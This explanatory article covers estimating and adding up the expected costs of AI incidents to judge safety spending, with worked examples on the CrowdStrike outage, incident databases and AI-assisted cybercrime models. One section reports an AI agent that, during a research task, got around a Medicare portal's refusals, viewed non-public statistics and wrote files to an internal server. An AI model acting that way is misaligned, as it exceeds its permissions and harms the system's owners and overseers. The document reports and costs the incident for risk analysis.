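# Estimating and adding up the expected costs of AI incidents to judge safety spending

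## What an expected incident cost is and what it is for

Cost-benefit analysis is a method for deciding whether to spend money. The analyst puts a money value on everything the spending would achieve and everything it would use up, and recommends going ahead if the benefits are larger. By this method, a town should install a $300,000 set of traffic lights if it expects them to prevent $500,000 worth of crashes. Governments apply the method to regulations, as US federal agencies do under Circular A-4, guidance from the Office of Management and Budget. The office rewrote the circular in 2023, then withdrew the new text in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*.

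People often argue for spending money on AI safety on the grounds that it costs less than the harm it would prevent. Safety spending here means any money that a developer, user or government spends to make AI incidents rarer or less harmful, such as a bank's budget for testing a chatbot before customers use it. The argument can support very large sums. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, from the National Bureau of Economic Research, starts from the value US policymakers place on a life, roughly $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person. If the danger lies within the next two decades, the same reasoning could support spending 5 percent of GDP every year to reduce it.

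Any such comparison rests on an estimate of what incidents cost, and that estimate has several parts that are easy to run together.

### Incidents, frequency and severity

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system leads to harm. For example, a hospital's AI system recommends the wrong dose and a patient falls ill. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, proposes a similar definition in *Name it to tame it*. That definition covers direct and indirect harm, including injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, harm to property, communities or the environment, and violations of human rights or of the laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights. If an event could cause harm but has not, the OECD classes it as a hazard. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems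 for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, instead count as incidents all events that "did or could have caused harm".

Frequency is the expected number of incidents of a given kind in a year, and severity is the cost of each one that happens. If a retailer's chatbot wrongly promises a refund about 50 times a year, and each promise costs the retailer $200, the frequency is 50 and the severity is $200. A rare incident has a frequency below 1, such as 0.01 for one with a 1-in-100 chance of happening each year.

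Expected cost is the sum of each possible cost multiplied by its probability. For one kind of incident, this equals frequency times average severity, so the retailer's false refunds have an expected cost of $10,000 a year. The figure is an average over possible outcomes and need not be close to the cost in any actual year. A 1-in-100 chance each year of losing $10 billion has an expected cost of $100 million a year, but the loss in any given year is either zero or $10 billion.

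Widening or narrowing the definition of an incident changes the frequency but may not change the expected cost. For example, a hospital that expects 10 harmful AI errors a year at $50,000 each has an expected annual cost of $500,000. If it also counts 90 near misses that cost nothing, it has 100 incidents at an average of $5,000 each, and the expected cost is still $500,000. The frequency and severity need to come from the same definition. Multiplying all 100 incidents by $50,000 would give $5 million, which is ten times too high.

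Public records make this mistake easy. The AI Incident Database, for example, is a public catalogue that relies on news reports. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search it for cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 12 entries for 2025. Some entries described one person and others described whole populations of users, so together they covered between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Multiplying 12 by the cost of one harm would underestimate the total cost by a factor of at least 800.

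### Baselines and lives

The analyst has to subtract the baseline, which is the harm that would have occurred without the system under study. If an AI tool misses 30 tumours a year in scans where radiologists would have missed 25, the tool has added 5 missed tumours. Safety measures also need a baseline, which is the harm that would occur without the measure. A company gets no credit for the effect of a filter that its largest customer had already required, because it would have installed the filter anyway.

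Analysts put a dollar figure on harm to people using the value of a statistical life, which is the total that a group of people will pay for small risk reductions that together prevent one expected death. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to lower their own risk of dying by 1 in 100,000, they would pay $14.2 million in total to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) sets the current US value at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012, in line with prices and real incomes. A measure that prevents two expected deaths a year therefore has an annual benefit of $28.4 million from avoided deaths alone. Because the value is based on what people pay to reduce small risks, it is much harder to defend when the risk is large or threatens everyone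 at once.

### The decision rule

A safety measure's benefit is its avoided cost, the amount by which it lowers expected cost. If a $4,000 filter cuts the retailer's false refunds from 50 a year to 20, it avoids 30 refunds of $200 each, or $6,000 a year. A measure is worth buying if its avoided cost exceeds its price, so the retailer should buy the filter.

At $8,000 a year the retailer should refuse the same filter, even though false refunds cost it $10,000, because the filter would save it less than $8,000. Total expected cost measures all the expected harm, while avoided cost measures the part that a particular measure would remove. Arguments for safety spending quite often confuse the two. If AI incidents cost far more than we spend on preventing them, that justifies spending more only if the extra money would prevent enough incidents. The $100,000 per person in the argument about existential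 risk is the value of removing a 1 percent risk entirely. A programme that cut the risk from 1 percent to 0.9 percent would be worth $10,000 a person on the same arithmetic, so the case for spending 5 percent of GDP depends heavily on how much the money would reduce the risk.

There is some reason to think the total expected cost will remain higher than what any measure can avoid. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) applies the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of accidents to AI. Perrow argued that in complex systems whose parts depend tightly on one another, failures combine in ways nobody can foresee, so some accidents will happen however good the safety devices are. AI agents are going into many such systems, and they act faster than people can respond. If Jackson is right, some of the expected cost cannot be prevented, though faster recovery could still make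 incidents less severe.

### Two incidents and two measures

Suppose a country faces two kinds of AI incident. Incident A is a familiar type of business failure, such as an AI coding agent deleting a company's live data. It happens 20 times a year and costs $2 million each time. Incident B is an AI failure that takes down a national payment system. It has a 1-in-100 chance of happening in any year and would cost $10 billion. These numbers are invented, but the spread in costs is realistic. Jackson cites scenarios that he and David Frelinger built in 2025 from past cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters, with costs ranging from millions of dollars to billions.

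The expected cost of A is $40 million a year and that of B is $100 million. Two safety measures cost $15 million a year each. One halves the frequency of A, and the other halves the chance of B.

| Incident | Expected cost per year | Avoided by halving it | Price of the measure | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $40 million | $20 million | $15 million | gain of $5 million |
| B, if the chance is 1 in 100 | $100 million | $50 million | $15 million | gain of $35 million |
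| B, if the chance is 1 in 1,000 | $10 million | $5 million | $15 million | loss of $10 million |

The measure against A passes whatever B costs, so someone who thought B impossible and someone who expected it within the decade could agree to buy it. The measure against B passes only if the chance of B is more than 3 in 1,000, the point at which half of B's expected cost equals the measure's $15 million price. Under the initial estimate, its gain is seven times as large as that of the measure against A. But if the true chance is 1 in 1,000, it saves only $5 million and the country should not buy it. Finding such a threshold is called break-even analysis, and it can let the decision-maker choose without settling on one probability.

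Even the safe-looking purchase can cost more than it saves if the baseline is lower. If companies are already fixing their coding agents, and A would fall to 12 incidents a year without the purchase, A's expected cost is $24 million. Halving that saves $12 million, which is less than the price.

### Estimating, adding and deciding

Adding the two expected costs gives an aggregate figure of $140 million a year for all kinds of AI incident. The alternative, a case-by-case decomposition, is to keep the estimates separate and judge each safety measure only against the incidents it affects. Choosing between these approaches involves three questions that people tend to treat as one when they debate safety spending.

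1. Can anyone estimate the cost of each kind of incident?
2. Can the estimates go into one sum?
3. Does the decision need the sum?

Estimating A's expected cost is very different from estimating B's. A has 20 incidents a year, so a few years of good records would be enough to check whether $40 million is about right. But good records are scarce. Alfi and Cone (2026) write in *Mapping the unknown* that nobody knows the full extent or financial impact of AI incidents, because no consistent system exists for tracking them, and that companies' disclosures in public filings tend to be generic. They have drafted a scheme for US financial services that sorts incidents by type and cause and separates direct from indirect costs, but they have not yet tested it with people in the industry. The obstacles to estimating A's cost are record-keeping problems like these, and better records would remove many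 of them.

The yearly chance of B, unlike that of A, can't be estimated by counting past incidents. A country would go ten years without the incident 90 percent of the time if the yearly chance were 1 in 100, and 99 percent of the time if it were 1 in 1,000, so a quiet decade does little to show which is right. Mengesha and colleagues propose that analysts decline to give an estimate when experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. The range for B spans a factor of 10, so an analyst could report it under that standard, but it would still leave open whether to buy the measure.

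The two estimates can be added only if they are in the same currency, cover the same year, count the same people's losses and don't count any loss twice. Even then, the uncertainty in the weaker estimate carries over to the total. If the chance of B is 1 in 1,000, the total drops from $140 million to $50 million, although the estimate for A is unchanged. A reader who sees only the total cannot tell that $40 million of it is fairly solid.

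Judging either measure in the example requires only an estimate of the expected cost it would reduce, not the sum of A and B. A government with only $15 million to spend would want both estimates, to see which measure saves more, but it still wouldn't need their total. The total can also mislead. A $60 million programme that only halves A loses $40 million a year, even though it costs far less than the $140 million of total expected harm.

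Adding does become necessary when one measure works against several kinds of incident. Suppose an emergency response team costs $12 million a year and cuts the severity of both A and B by a tenth. It avoids $4 million in expected costs from A and $10 million from B, so it is worth having, though neither saving would justify it alone. If the probability of B is 1 in 1,000 instead, the savings are $4 million and $1 million, and the team costs more than it saves. This calculation only requires adding the avoided costs of the incidents that the team affects, which is easier than totalling the cost of every AI incident.

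The full total of incident costs has a different use. Subtracting it from the gains from AI shows whether using AI leaves a firm or a country better off, but not which safety measures to buy. Jackson is concerned with this overall balance, and argues that incidents well short of a national catastrophe could, if there were enough of them, cancel much of the benefit of AI or even turn it into a loss. On that view, a country that adopts AI later but handles incidents better could overtake one that adopted it first.

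All these answers can depend on who is asking, because a firm, an insurer and a government count different losses. Suppose a single firm with $500 million in assets is the likely cause of B. It cannot lose more than it owns, so its expected cost from B is $5 million a year rather than $100 million, and halving the chance of B saves it $2.5 million. The firm will therefore turn down a $15 million measure that would save the country $50 million. An insurer counts the claims it has to pay. If its policies pay at most $1 million for each incident of type A, halving A saves it $10 million, so it too would refuse to pay for the measure alone. A government may count the losses of everyone in the country, including deaths, but it still has to decide whether to count losses abroad. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. Jackson cites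 estimates of more than $5 billion in costs for US firms and about $13 billion worldwide, so a US agency that left out foreign losses would have put the severity at less than half the worldwide figure.

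## Working out what past incidents cost

To cost a past incident, the analyst decides whose losses to count and then works through five kinds of cost:

- Direct loss is what an organisation loses while its systems are failing, such as a shop's missed sales.
- Response and repair is the staff time, outside help and equipment it needs to get working again.
- Losses to third parties fall on customers, suppliers and bystanders.
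- Legal costs include lawyers' fees, settlements and fines.
- Lost trust is the business that goes elsewhere afterwards because customers no longer rely on the organisation.

Suppose a furniture retailer's AI agent cancels orders by mistake for a day. With invented numbers, the costs to the retailer and to society as a whole might look like this:

| Cost | To the retailer | To society | Why they differ |
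|---|---|---|---|
| Profit on cancelled orders | $400,000 | $200,000 | Half the customers buy from a competitor, which gains the profit |
| Repair | $150,000 | $150,000 | |
| Harm to customers | $100,000 | $100,000 | No difference, because the retailer compensates them in full |
| Lawyers | $50,000 | $50,000 | |
| Lost trust | $200,000 | $0 | Customers who leave take their business to a competitor |
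| Total | $900,000 | $500,000 | |

The totals differ because some of the losses are transfers, where one party gains what another loses. Transfers cancel out when the analyst adds up everyone's gains and losses. The compensation is also a transfer. It moves $100,000 of harm from the customers to the retailer, so society loses $100,000 whether or not the retailer pays. Adding the compensation to the customers' harm would count the same loss twice.

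The retailer should use $900,000 when it sets its own budget, because it loses that much, but a government deciding whether to fund a safety measure should use $500,000.

### The CrowdStrike outage

A faulty CrowdStrike update crashed more than 8.5 million Windows computers on 19 July 2024. This was an ordinary software failure, but a bad update to a widely used AI model could also stop many organisations at once. The cost estimates that Jackson cites, roughly $5 billion for the US and $13 billion worldwide, are therefore a useful test of the procedure.

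The US figure comes from Parametrix's *CrowdStrike’s Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024). Parametrix, which sells insurance against outages, excluded Microsoft, whose software was central to the outage, and judged that 124 of the other 499 Fortune 500 companies were disrupted. Using its own model of outage costs, it estimated their direct losses at $5.4 billion, an average of about $44 million each. The largest losses were in healthcare ($1.94 billion), banking ($1.15 billion) and airlines ($0.86 billion), according to Dark Reading's *CrowdStrike Outage Losses Estimated at a Staggering $5.4B*.

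The figure covers only large companies, so it leaves out smaller US businesses, public bodies and households. It also leaves out losses that spread from the 124 companies to others that depended on them, and Parametrix expects the overall impact to be higher for that reason. The estimate was also early. Parametrix announced it in a press release on 24 July, five days after the outage, while some companies were still repairing their computers (Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024)).

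It is much harder to find out who produced the $13 billion figure. Jackson cites three sources for the two numbers, and one of them, Kovrr's *The UK Cost of the CrowdStrike Incident* (2024), estimates only the British cost. The only $13 billion figure in it is the inflation-adjusted cost of NotPetya, a 2017 cyberattack. Someone may have copied the wrong number, or the figure may come from Jackson's other two sources, an earlier RAND report and an article in the magazine *CIO*. Semafor reported that Parametrix gave Reuters a similar worldwide estimate, saying the cost could be $15 billion.

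Kovrr, which sells models of cyber risk, put the cost to Britain at £1.7 billion to £2.3 billion, or roughly $2.2 billion to $3 billion. It based this on the number of firms that use this type of security software and CrowdStrike's market share, and assumed that systems were down for one working day on average. Unlike Parametrix, it included the cost of the response and later expenses such as litigation. The US economy is about eight times as large as Britain's, so the same damage relative to GDP would have cost the United States $17 billion to $24 billion, more than either worldwide estimate. CrowdStrike's market share may differ between the two countries, but the mismatch suggests that the worldwide estimates could be wrong by a factor of two or more.

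None of these figures separates losses from transfers, and the difference could be large. Delta Air Lines' chief executive put the airline's loss at $500 million, according to Fortune (2024), and Delta estimated that it might owe customers $380 million after cancelling about 7,000 flights, according to ABC News' *CrowdStrike estimates the tech meltdown caused by its bungling*. If the $380 million is part of the $500 million, about three quarters of Delta's loss was a transfer to its passengers. To estimate the cost to society, an analyst would replace that transfer with the value of the trips and time the passengers lost, which could be smaller or larger.

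Insurance payments are also transfers. Parametrix expected insurers to cover 10 to 20 percent of the $5.4 billion, which would shift that share of the loss to them without increasing the total.

Lost trust is probably the easiest cost to get wrong, because a fall in share price can be mistaken for a measure of it. CrowdStrike's market value dropped by more than $20 billion, although the company put the reduction in its sales at only $60 million. Share prices fall partly because investors expect lost sales and lawsuits, so adding the fall in market value to those costs counts them twice. The price can also recover. ABC News reported in August 2024 that CrowdStrike's drop had shrunk to about $10 billion, and Raconteur later described the company as having regained much of the value it lost.

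Falls in the whole market are even less useful. Kovrr notes that the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, lost about $336 billion in value, which it attributes partly to the outage. That is more than 60 times Parametrix's estimate, and share prices move for many other reasons. To estimate the cost of lost trust, the analyst would do better to count the customers who left CrowdStrike and subtract what its competitors gained from them.

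Company losses also leave out harm to people. The technology chief of an IT consulting firm told Communications of the ACM that an outage on this scale had caused deaths, but gave no number. A full cost estimate would require comparing hospital records from that week with those from ordinary weeks to see whether more patients died.

### Deciding what share AI caused

The cost of an incident depends on the baseline it is measured against. Parametrix monitors 6,000 technology companies, and about 300 of them report a service interruption on an ordinary workday. On the day of the CrowdStrike outage, 700 did, so the outage probably accounts for about 400 of those reports. Companies also rated 39 percent of the interruptions critical that day, compared with the usual 18 percent, so the number of critical interruptions rose from about 54 to about 273.

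The baseline has to come from ordinary days. On 18 July, the day before the CrowdStrike outage, 419 companies reported interruptions because part of Microsoft's Azure cloud service had failed. An analyst who used that day as the baseline would underestimate the CrowdStrike outage's effect by more than a quarter.

Blame is harder to divide when a loss needed two causes. ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security staff, reports that CrowdStrike and Microsoft argue Delta lost so much because of its own poor management. The average loss for an airline in Parametrix's model was $143 million. If Delta would have lost that much with an ordinary recovery, its slow recovery caused $357 million of its $500 million loss. But Delta would have lost nothing without the faulty update, so the update caused all $500 million. The two amounts add up to $857 million, which is more than Delta lost.

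There is no contradiction here, because each amount answers a different question about spending. Better testing at CrowdStrike could have saved Delta $500 million, and a better recovery plan at Delta could have saved it $357 million. Doing both would still have saved only $500 million. (Delta is also larger than the average airline on the list, so $357 million is probably too high.)

Suppose a coding agent deletes a database that a company forgot to back up, and the company loses $2 million. With a backup, it would have lost $100,000. The company should attribute the full $2 million to the agent when deciding whether to limit the agent's permissions, and $1.9 million to the missing backup when deciding whether to buy backups. Splitting the loss equally between the two causes would give the wrong figure for both decisions.

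Even a careful estimate of what one incident cost may be a poor guide to the cost of the next. Parametrix warns insurers against modeling cloud provider failures on the CrowdStrike outage alone, because healthcare companies use CrowdStrike heavily but were less exposed to the cloud outages Parametrix had studied. An outage at an AI company would affect yet another mix of customers.

### What incident databases record

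Estimating costs one incident at a time requires a list of incidents. The two best-known public lists are the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, and both rely on news reports. The OECD's monitor collects and classifies the reports automatically, while human editors run the AI Incident Database.

A typical entry in the AI Incident Database describes a privacy breach involving ChatGPT and applicants to a housing programme in New South Wales, Australia. It gives the date of the incident, the alleged developer and user of the system, the people harmed and the number of news reports, in this case two. The entry has no field for cost. The database includes both alleged harms and near harms, while the OECD classes near harms separately as hazards, so totals from the two lists aren't comparable.

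Neither total measures how often AI causes harm per use. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count also depends on how many people use AI and how likely anyone is to report the harm. If an AI tool's users double in a year and journalists cover 10 percent of its failures instead of 5 percent, recorded incidents quadruple even though the tool is no less safe.

A search for chatbot cases involving self-harm found 2 entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Only six of the 12 were about individual people. Three were reports of safety tests in which researchers got a chatbot to give harmful answers, and three were composite stories about many users. The sixfold rise in entries is therefore weak evidence of how much more often people came to harm.

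News coverage also captures some harms better than others. Mengesha and colleagues note that the databases over-represent sudden, dramatic events reported in English and under-represent harms that build up slowly or are spread thinly across many people. Multiplying the number of reported incidents by their average cost could therefore give a total that is too high or too low, because it may count too few incidents and assign too high a cost to each.

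The gaps in incident databases can be large, as they are in finance. Gupta, Papyshev and Kwok (2025), in *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble*, searched the AI Incident Database and similar catalogues in December 2024. Multiple algorithmic trading incidents that news outlets or regulators had already made public were missing from all of them. Many more have probably never been made public, because financial firms report trading failures to regulators in confidence, and regulators withhold the reports to avoid unsettling markets or exposing trading strategies.

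Gupta and colleagues propose that regulators put significant incidents into a shared, partly public database. An incident would qualify if AI-driven trades moved a price by more than 5 percent or pushed trading volume more than 20 percent away from its 30-day average. The database would reveal types of failure that existing lists miss, but it would be of limited use for estimating expected cost. To protect confidential information, it would leave out dates and record price and volume changes only as percentages, so nobody could use it to work out how many incidents happen in a year or how much money they cost. Gupta and colleagues tested the design on 2,999 synthetic incidents, so their results don't provide real frequencies or costs either.

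New reporting laws may not soon fill the gap in data on past incidents. According to Mengesha and colleagues, as of May 2026 only the European Union and California required reports specifically about AI incidents, with New York to follow in 2027. None of these laws requires the authorities to publish the reports.

### Company records and surveys

Companies know more about their own losses than journalists do, and Alfi and Cone have tried to give them a standard way to record what they know. Oxford Economics drafted their framework with the IT services company HCLTech. They reviewed published reports and articles on AI risk, searched public companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and compared other researchers' classification schemes.

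Under the framework, a bank would record four things about an incident: its type, such as an error in risk assessment or in carrying out a trade; its cause, such as bad data or a technical fault; its impacts, starting with direct and indirect financial losses; and background details, such as the kind of AI and the part of the business that used it. This is close to the information needed to estimate an incident's cost. Separating direct from indirect losses matches the first steps of the procedure, and recording causes would help determine how much of the loss to attribute to AI.

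So far, though, nobody has filled in the framework with actual figures. The generic language in company filings could help Alfi and Cone choose categories but not estimate the amounts in them. Until firms test the framework, it is also unclear whether they keep the records it requires, such as staff hours spent on each incident.

Surveys could supply some of the missing numbers, because an executive may tell a pollster about a loss that the company would never disclose by name. But surveys often ask for a range instead of an exact sum, which limits what anyone can calculate from them. Suppose 200 companies answer a survey about their losses from AI over the past year:

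| Loss in the past year | Companies |
|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| Under $1 million | 90 |
| $1 million to $10 million | 40 |
| Over $10 million | 10 |

According to these answers, a quarter of the companies lost at least $1 million. If every company lost the smallest amount in its band, the total for all the companies would be $140 million, or an average of $700,000 each, so this is the minimum loss.

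The average is harder to estimate because the top band has no upper limit. If we take the midpoint of each lower band and assume that the ten worst-hit companies lost $10 million each, the average is $1.8 million. If those ten lost $50 million each, it is $3.8 million. Changing the assumption about 5 percent of the companies more than doubles the average, and the survey doesn't show which assumption is closer to the truth.

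Self-reported losses have other weaknesses that better bands wouldn't fix. Companies that have suffered an incident may be more or less willing to answer than those that haven't. Companies will also differ on what counts as an AI loss. If a bank reports as a loss money that its AI supplier refunded, and the supplier reports the refund too, the survey counts that money twice. The answers also give a yearly loss for each company, which already combines frequency and severity, so multiplying it by a number of incidents would count frequency twice.

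Companies would also have to subtract the losses they would have had without AI, which can be large. Oxford Economics (2024), working with the software company Splunk, estimated that computer downtime from all causes cost the world's 2,000 largest companies about $400 billion, or 9 percent of their profits, an average of $200 million each. A company that blamed AI for all its downtime could easily overstate its AI losses many times over.

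### The Medicare portal breach

An incident from 2026 shows how the procedure works when no cost has been published. In June an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI had asked it to research public spending on medicine as part of an internal test. When the portal refused some of its requests, the agent got around the restrictions. It viewed aggregate statistics and internal file names that were not public, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It also wrote files to an internal server, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026).

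The Medicare breach by an OpenAI agent took place on 18 June. OpenAI discovered it on 11 August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach. Jose and Thomas (2026), in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*, report that the portal held no individual medical claims, patient histories or bank details. They also report that three other government health-related websites may have been affected and that the government set up a task force. Neither the government nor OpenAI gave a cost when the breach became public in September.

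Direct loss seems to be small, since nobody has reported that the portal stopped working or that the agent took money or patient records. Most of the cost is likely to be response and repair. With invented numbers, a rough costing might run as follows:

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Government investigation | 30 staff for three months at A$15,000 a month each | A$1.35 million |
| Checks at three other agencies | A$200,000 each | A$0.6 million |
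| OpenAI's investigation | Staff time and technical help to the government | A$1 million |
| Task force | Half of a A$2 million budget | A$1 million |
| Total | | A$3.95 million |

To replace these guesses, an analyst would need timesheets, contractors' invoices and the task force's accounts. The analyst would count only part of the task force's budget, because the task force is also reviewing other AI-related cyber incidents and whether Australian law is adequate. The analyst would also count only part of the security work on the portal. Closing the gap that the agent used is a repair, but a general upgrade also protects against human hackers, and the government might have paid for it anyway. If a court fined OpenAI, the fine would be a transfer to the Australian government, but the lawyers' time would be a real cost.

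Deciding what AI caused is fairly simple in this case. The June breach would not have happened without the agent, so the full cost of the response counts as a cost of the incident. Other causes were weak security at the portal and the failure to detect the breach, which the government is investigating. Fixing either problem could have avoided much of the same cost.

Lost trust is the item most likely to change the total. If the news made Australians less willing to use government health services online, the cost could exceed everything in the table. To find out whether it did, the analyst would need usage figures from before and after September. Some of the lost trust might come from the 84-day delay rather than the breach itself, and faster notification would have avoided that part.

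The 2022 attack on Medibank, an Australian health insurer, is better documented and is useful as a guide to which costs to look for. In 2023, iTnews reported that Medibank's direct technology costs were only A$7.5 million and that administration made up most of the expense. An early costing of the Medicare breach that covered only the technical repairs could likewise miss most of the bill. Medibank's total would be far too high an estimate for the Medicare breach, because the Medibank hackers stole customers' personal data, which the Medicare portal did not hold. In August 2024, iTnews reported that Medibank expected the attack to have cost it A$126 million by mid-2025, before any legal or regulatory penalties.

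## Estimating the frequency and cost of future incidents

Even a complete record of what past incidents cost would not show what next year's will cost. Suppose a software company's AI agents delete customers' data 10, 20 and 40 times in three successive years, an average of about 23 times a year. If the number doubles again, the company will have 80 incidents in the fourth year, and a budget based on that average will cover fewer than a third of them.

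Past averages predict car crashes fairly well because next year's cars and drivers will be much like this year's. AI changes faster, both in how much people use it and in how often each use goes wrong. If a hospital triples its use of an AI note-taking tool while a new model halves the errors per note, total errors will still rise by 50 percent. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) says that exposure to AI risks is growing because AI is being adopted more widely and rapidly becoming more capable.

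Those gains can make new kinds of incident possible within months. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports how AI agents performed in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, completed the attack in none of its 15 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, completed it in 6 of 10. An analyst who averaged the earlier models' results would have estimated a success rate of zero.

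*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that a shortage of skilled labour has been the main limit on the number of cyberattacks, and that AI is removing that limit. If so, past attack numbers reflect a shortage that future attackers won't face. Severity changes too, as the paper cites a 2024 International Monetary Fund finding that extreme cyber losses had quadrupled in size since 2017.

Extending the latest trend isn't reliable either, because developers fix faults and defenders also use AI. The software company's 40 deletions might fall to 5 after one change to its agents' permissions.

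### Six steps from a scenario to yearly damage

An analyst who can't rely on past averages can instead model how an incident happens and estimate each part separately. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out six steps for doing this:

1. Choose scenarios. The analyst sorts possible incidents by who causes them, who suffers them and how they happen, then picks a representative set.
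2. Break each scenario into factors. For a crime, these are the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success.
3. Estimate the baseline, which is the yearly damage if attackers make little or no use of AI.
4. Choose indicators of how much AI could help, such as scores on benchmarks (standard tests of what a model can do).
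5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system with a given score.
6. Combine the answers in a computer simulation of yearly damage.

Suppose 50 gangs each try to extort money from small firms 20 times a year. If 5 percent of attempts succeed and each success costs $1 million, the baseline damage is $50 million a year. Suppose experts estimate that AI would raise the number of gangs to 60, the attempts per gang to 30 and the success rate to 6 percent. Expected damage becomes $108 million a year, so AI adds $58 million. No factor rose by more than half, but the total more than doubled because the increases multiply.

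The fifth step is a form of expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probability estimates from specialists. Each expert gives a most likely value and a range for every factor. The experts then discuss their disagreements, and each gives a second set of estimates.

Tying the estimates to benchmark scores helps keep them current as the frequency of incidents changes. When a developer releases a new model, the analyst can look up its score and update the estimate without consulting the experts again. This works only if the experts were right about how benchmark scores relate to crime, and there is little data to check that.

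In the sixth step, the computer picks a value for each factor from an expert's range, multiplies the values together and repeats this many times to estimate how likely each level of damage is. Multiplying uncertain factors quickly widens the range of possible damage. If each of the four factors has a 90 percent range from half to double the best guess, and the errors are unrelated, the range for yearly damage runs from roughly a quarter to four times the best guess. For the gangs, that would be $27 million to $432 million.

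### What the method found about cybercrime

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the six steps to nine cybercrime scenarios. Nine human experts took part, but they estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario. To scale up the estimation, the team also had language models act as experts, and one human specialist checked the models' answers for implausible values.

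In seven of the nine scenarios, expected damage was higher with the AI of 2025 than without it. It was significantly higher still if AI could reliably do every task in the two benchmarks the team used. All four factors contributed to the increases, and none was the main cause across the scenarios.

Leading models have since reached about 93 percent on one of those benchmarks, Cybench, so Anterola and colleagues left it out of their own calculation. Once several models score near the maximum, an analyst can't use the benchmark to tell which of them would help criminals more, and needs a harder test and a new round of expert estimates.

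The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, partly because a probability can't go above 100 percent, whereas the number of attackers could double or grow a hundredfold. They also disagreed more as the benchmark tasks got harder. Forecasts are therefore least certain for the more capable models that safety planners have to budget for.

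The simulated experts gave probabilities similar to the humans' but often predicted much smaller increases in quantities. Their estimates of total risk were lower, and they were more certain of them. If the humans are closer to the truth, results based on simulated experts understate both the risk and the uncertainty. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage. The results are more useful for identifying the factor the experts disagree about most, where new evidence would help.

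### Putting a dollar figure on AI-assisted cybercrime

Anterola and colleagues calculate a yearly total. For each kind of cybercrime, they multiply the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtract the baseline. They chose the inputs to illustrate the method, and they warn against using them to decide whether to release a model.

They divide cybercrime into ten kinds, which together cause a baseline of $500 billion in harm a year. One kind is ransomware against large organisations, where criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment. The baseline for this kind is 50,000 attempts a year, of which half succeed at a cost of $4 million each, or $100 billion. They assume that if anyone could use a model as capable as Mythos Preview, there would be 10 percent more attempts, and that 60 percent of those 5,000 extra attempts would succeed, as 6 out of 10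 of the model's did in the simulated attack. The added harm would be $12 billion a year.

The added harm across all ten kinds is $67.9 billion a year. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which completed the simulated attack in 2 of 10 attempts, it is $55.9 billion.

The gap between the two models is small because the test affects only two of the ten kinds of crime. A model that never completed the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion. Most of the total comes from simple, high-volume crimes such as email fraud, where the estimates assume 10 to 20 percent more attempts. Ten trials are also too few to separate the models reliably. A result of 2 in 10 is consistent with a true success rate from 3 to 56 percent, which would put GPT-5.5's total between about $51 billion and $67 billion.

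The $67.9 billion also leaves out part of the formula, because it counts only the extra attempts and assumes existing attackers gain nothing from the model. If existing ransomware attackers used the model too, and 60 percent of all 55,000 attempts succeeded, the harm would be $132 billion, which is $32 billion above the baseline instead of $12 billion. Making the same change for the six most common kinds of crime raises the total from $67.9 billion to about $164 billion.

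The calculation also leaves out defenders' use of AI, which would reduce the expected harm. If better defences cancelled half of the added harm from the simple crimes, the total would fall to $43.1 billion.

Anterola and colleagues also vary the baseline and the rules on who may use the model:

| Who can use a model like Mythos Preview | Added harm if the baseline is $100 billion | If it is $500 billion | If it is $1 trillion |
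|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, on their own computers | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
| Anyone, through the developer's service | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, with safety filters | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Vetted users only | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |
| The developer's staff only | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

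The differences between rows are avoided costs. With the middle baseline, adding safety filters to the developer's service would avoid $28.6 billion a year. But such estimates combine two guesses, the amount of harm and the share of it that filters or vetting would remove.

The authors make a firm claim only about access through the developer's service without these restrictions. They estimate that such access adds more than $1 billion a year in harm with every baseline in the table, and they take the $1 billion figure from California law. At the lowest baseline, their other inputs would have to be almost 14 times too high for the added harm to fall below $1 billion.

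### Where the $500 billion baseline comes from

Every figure in the table rises and falls in proportion to the baseline. Anterola and colleagues took theirs from Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Global Cybercrime Damages*, who estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate has three parts:

| Part | Main source | Estimate |
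|---|---|---|
| Money lost by individuals | A 2020 survey of about 10,000 US adults | $200 billion |
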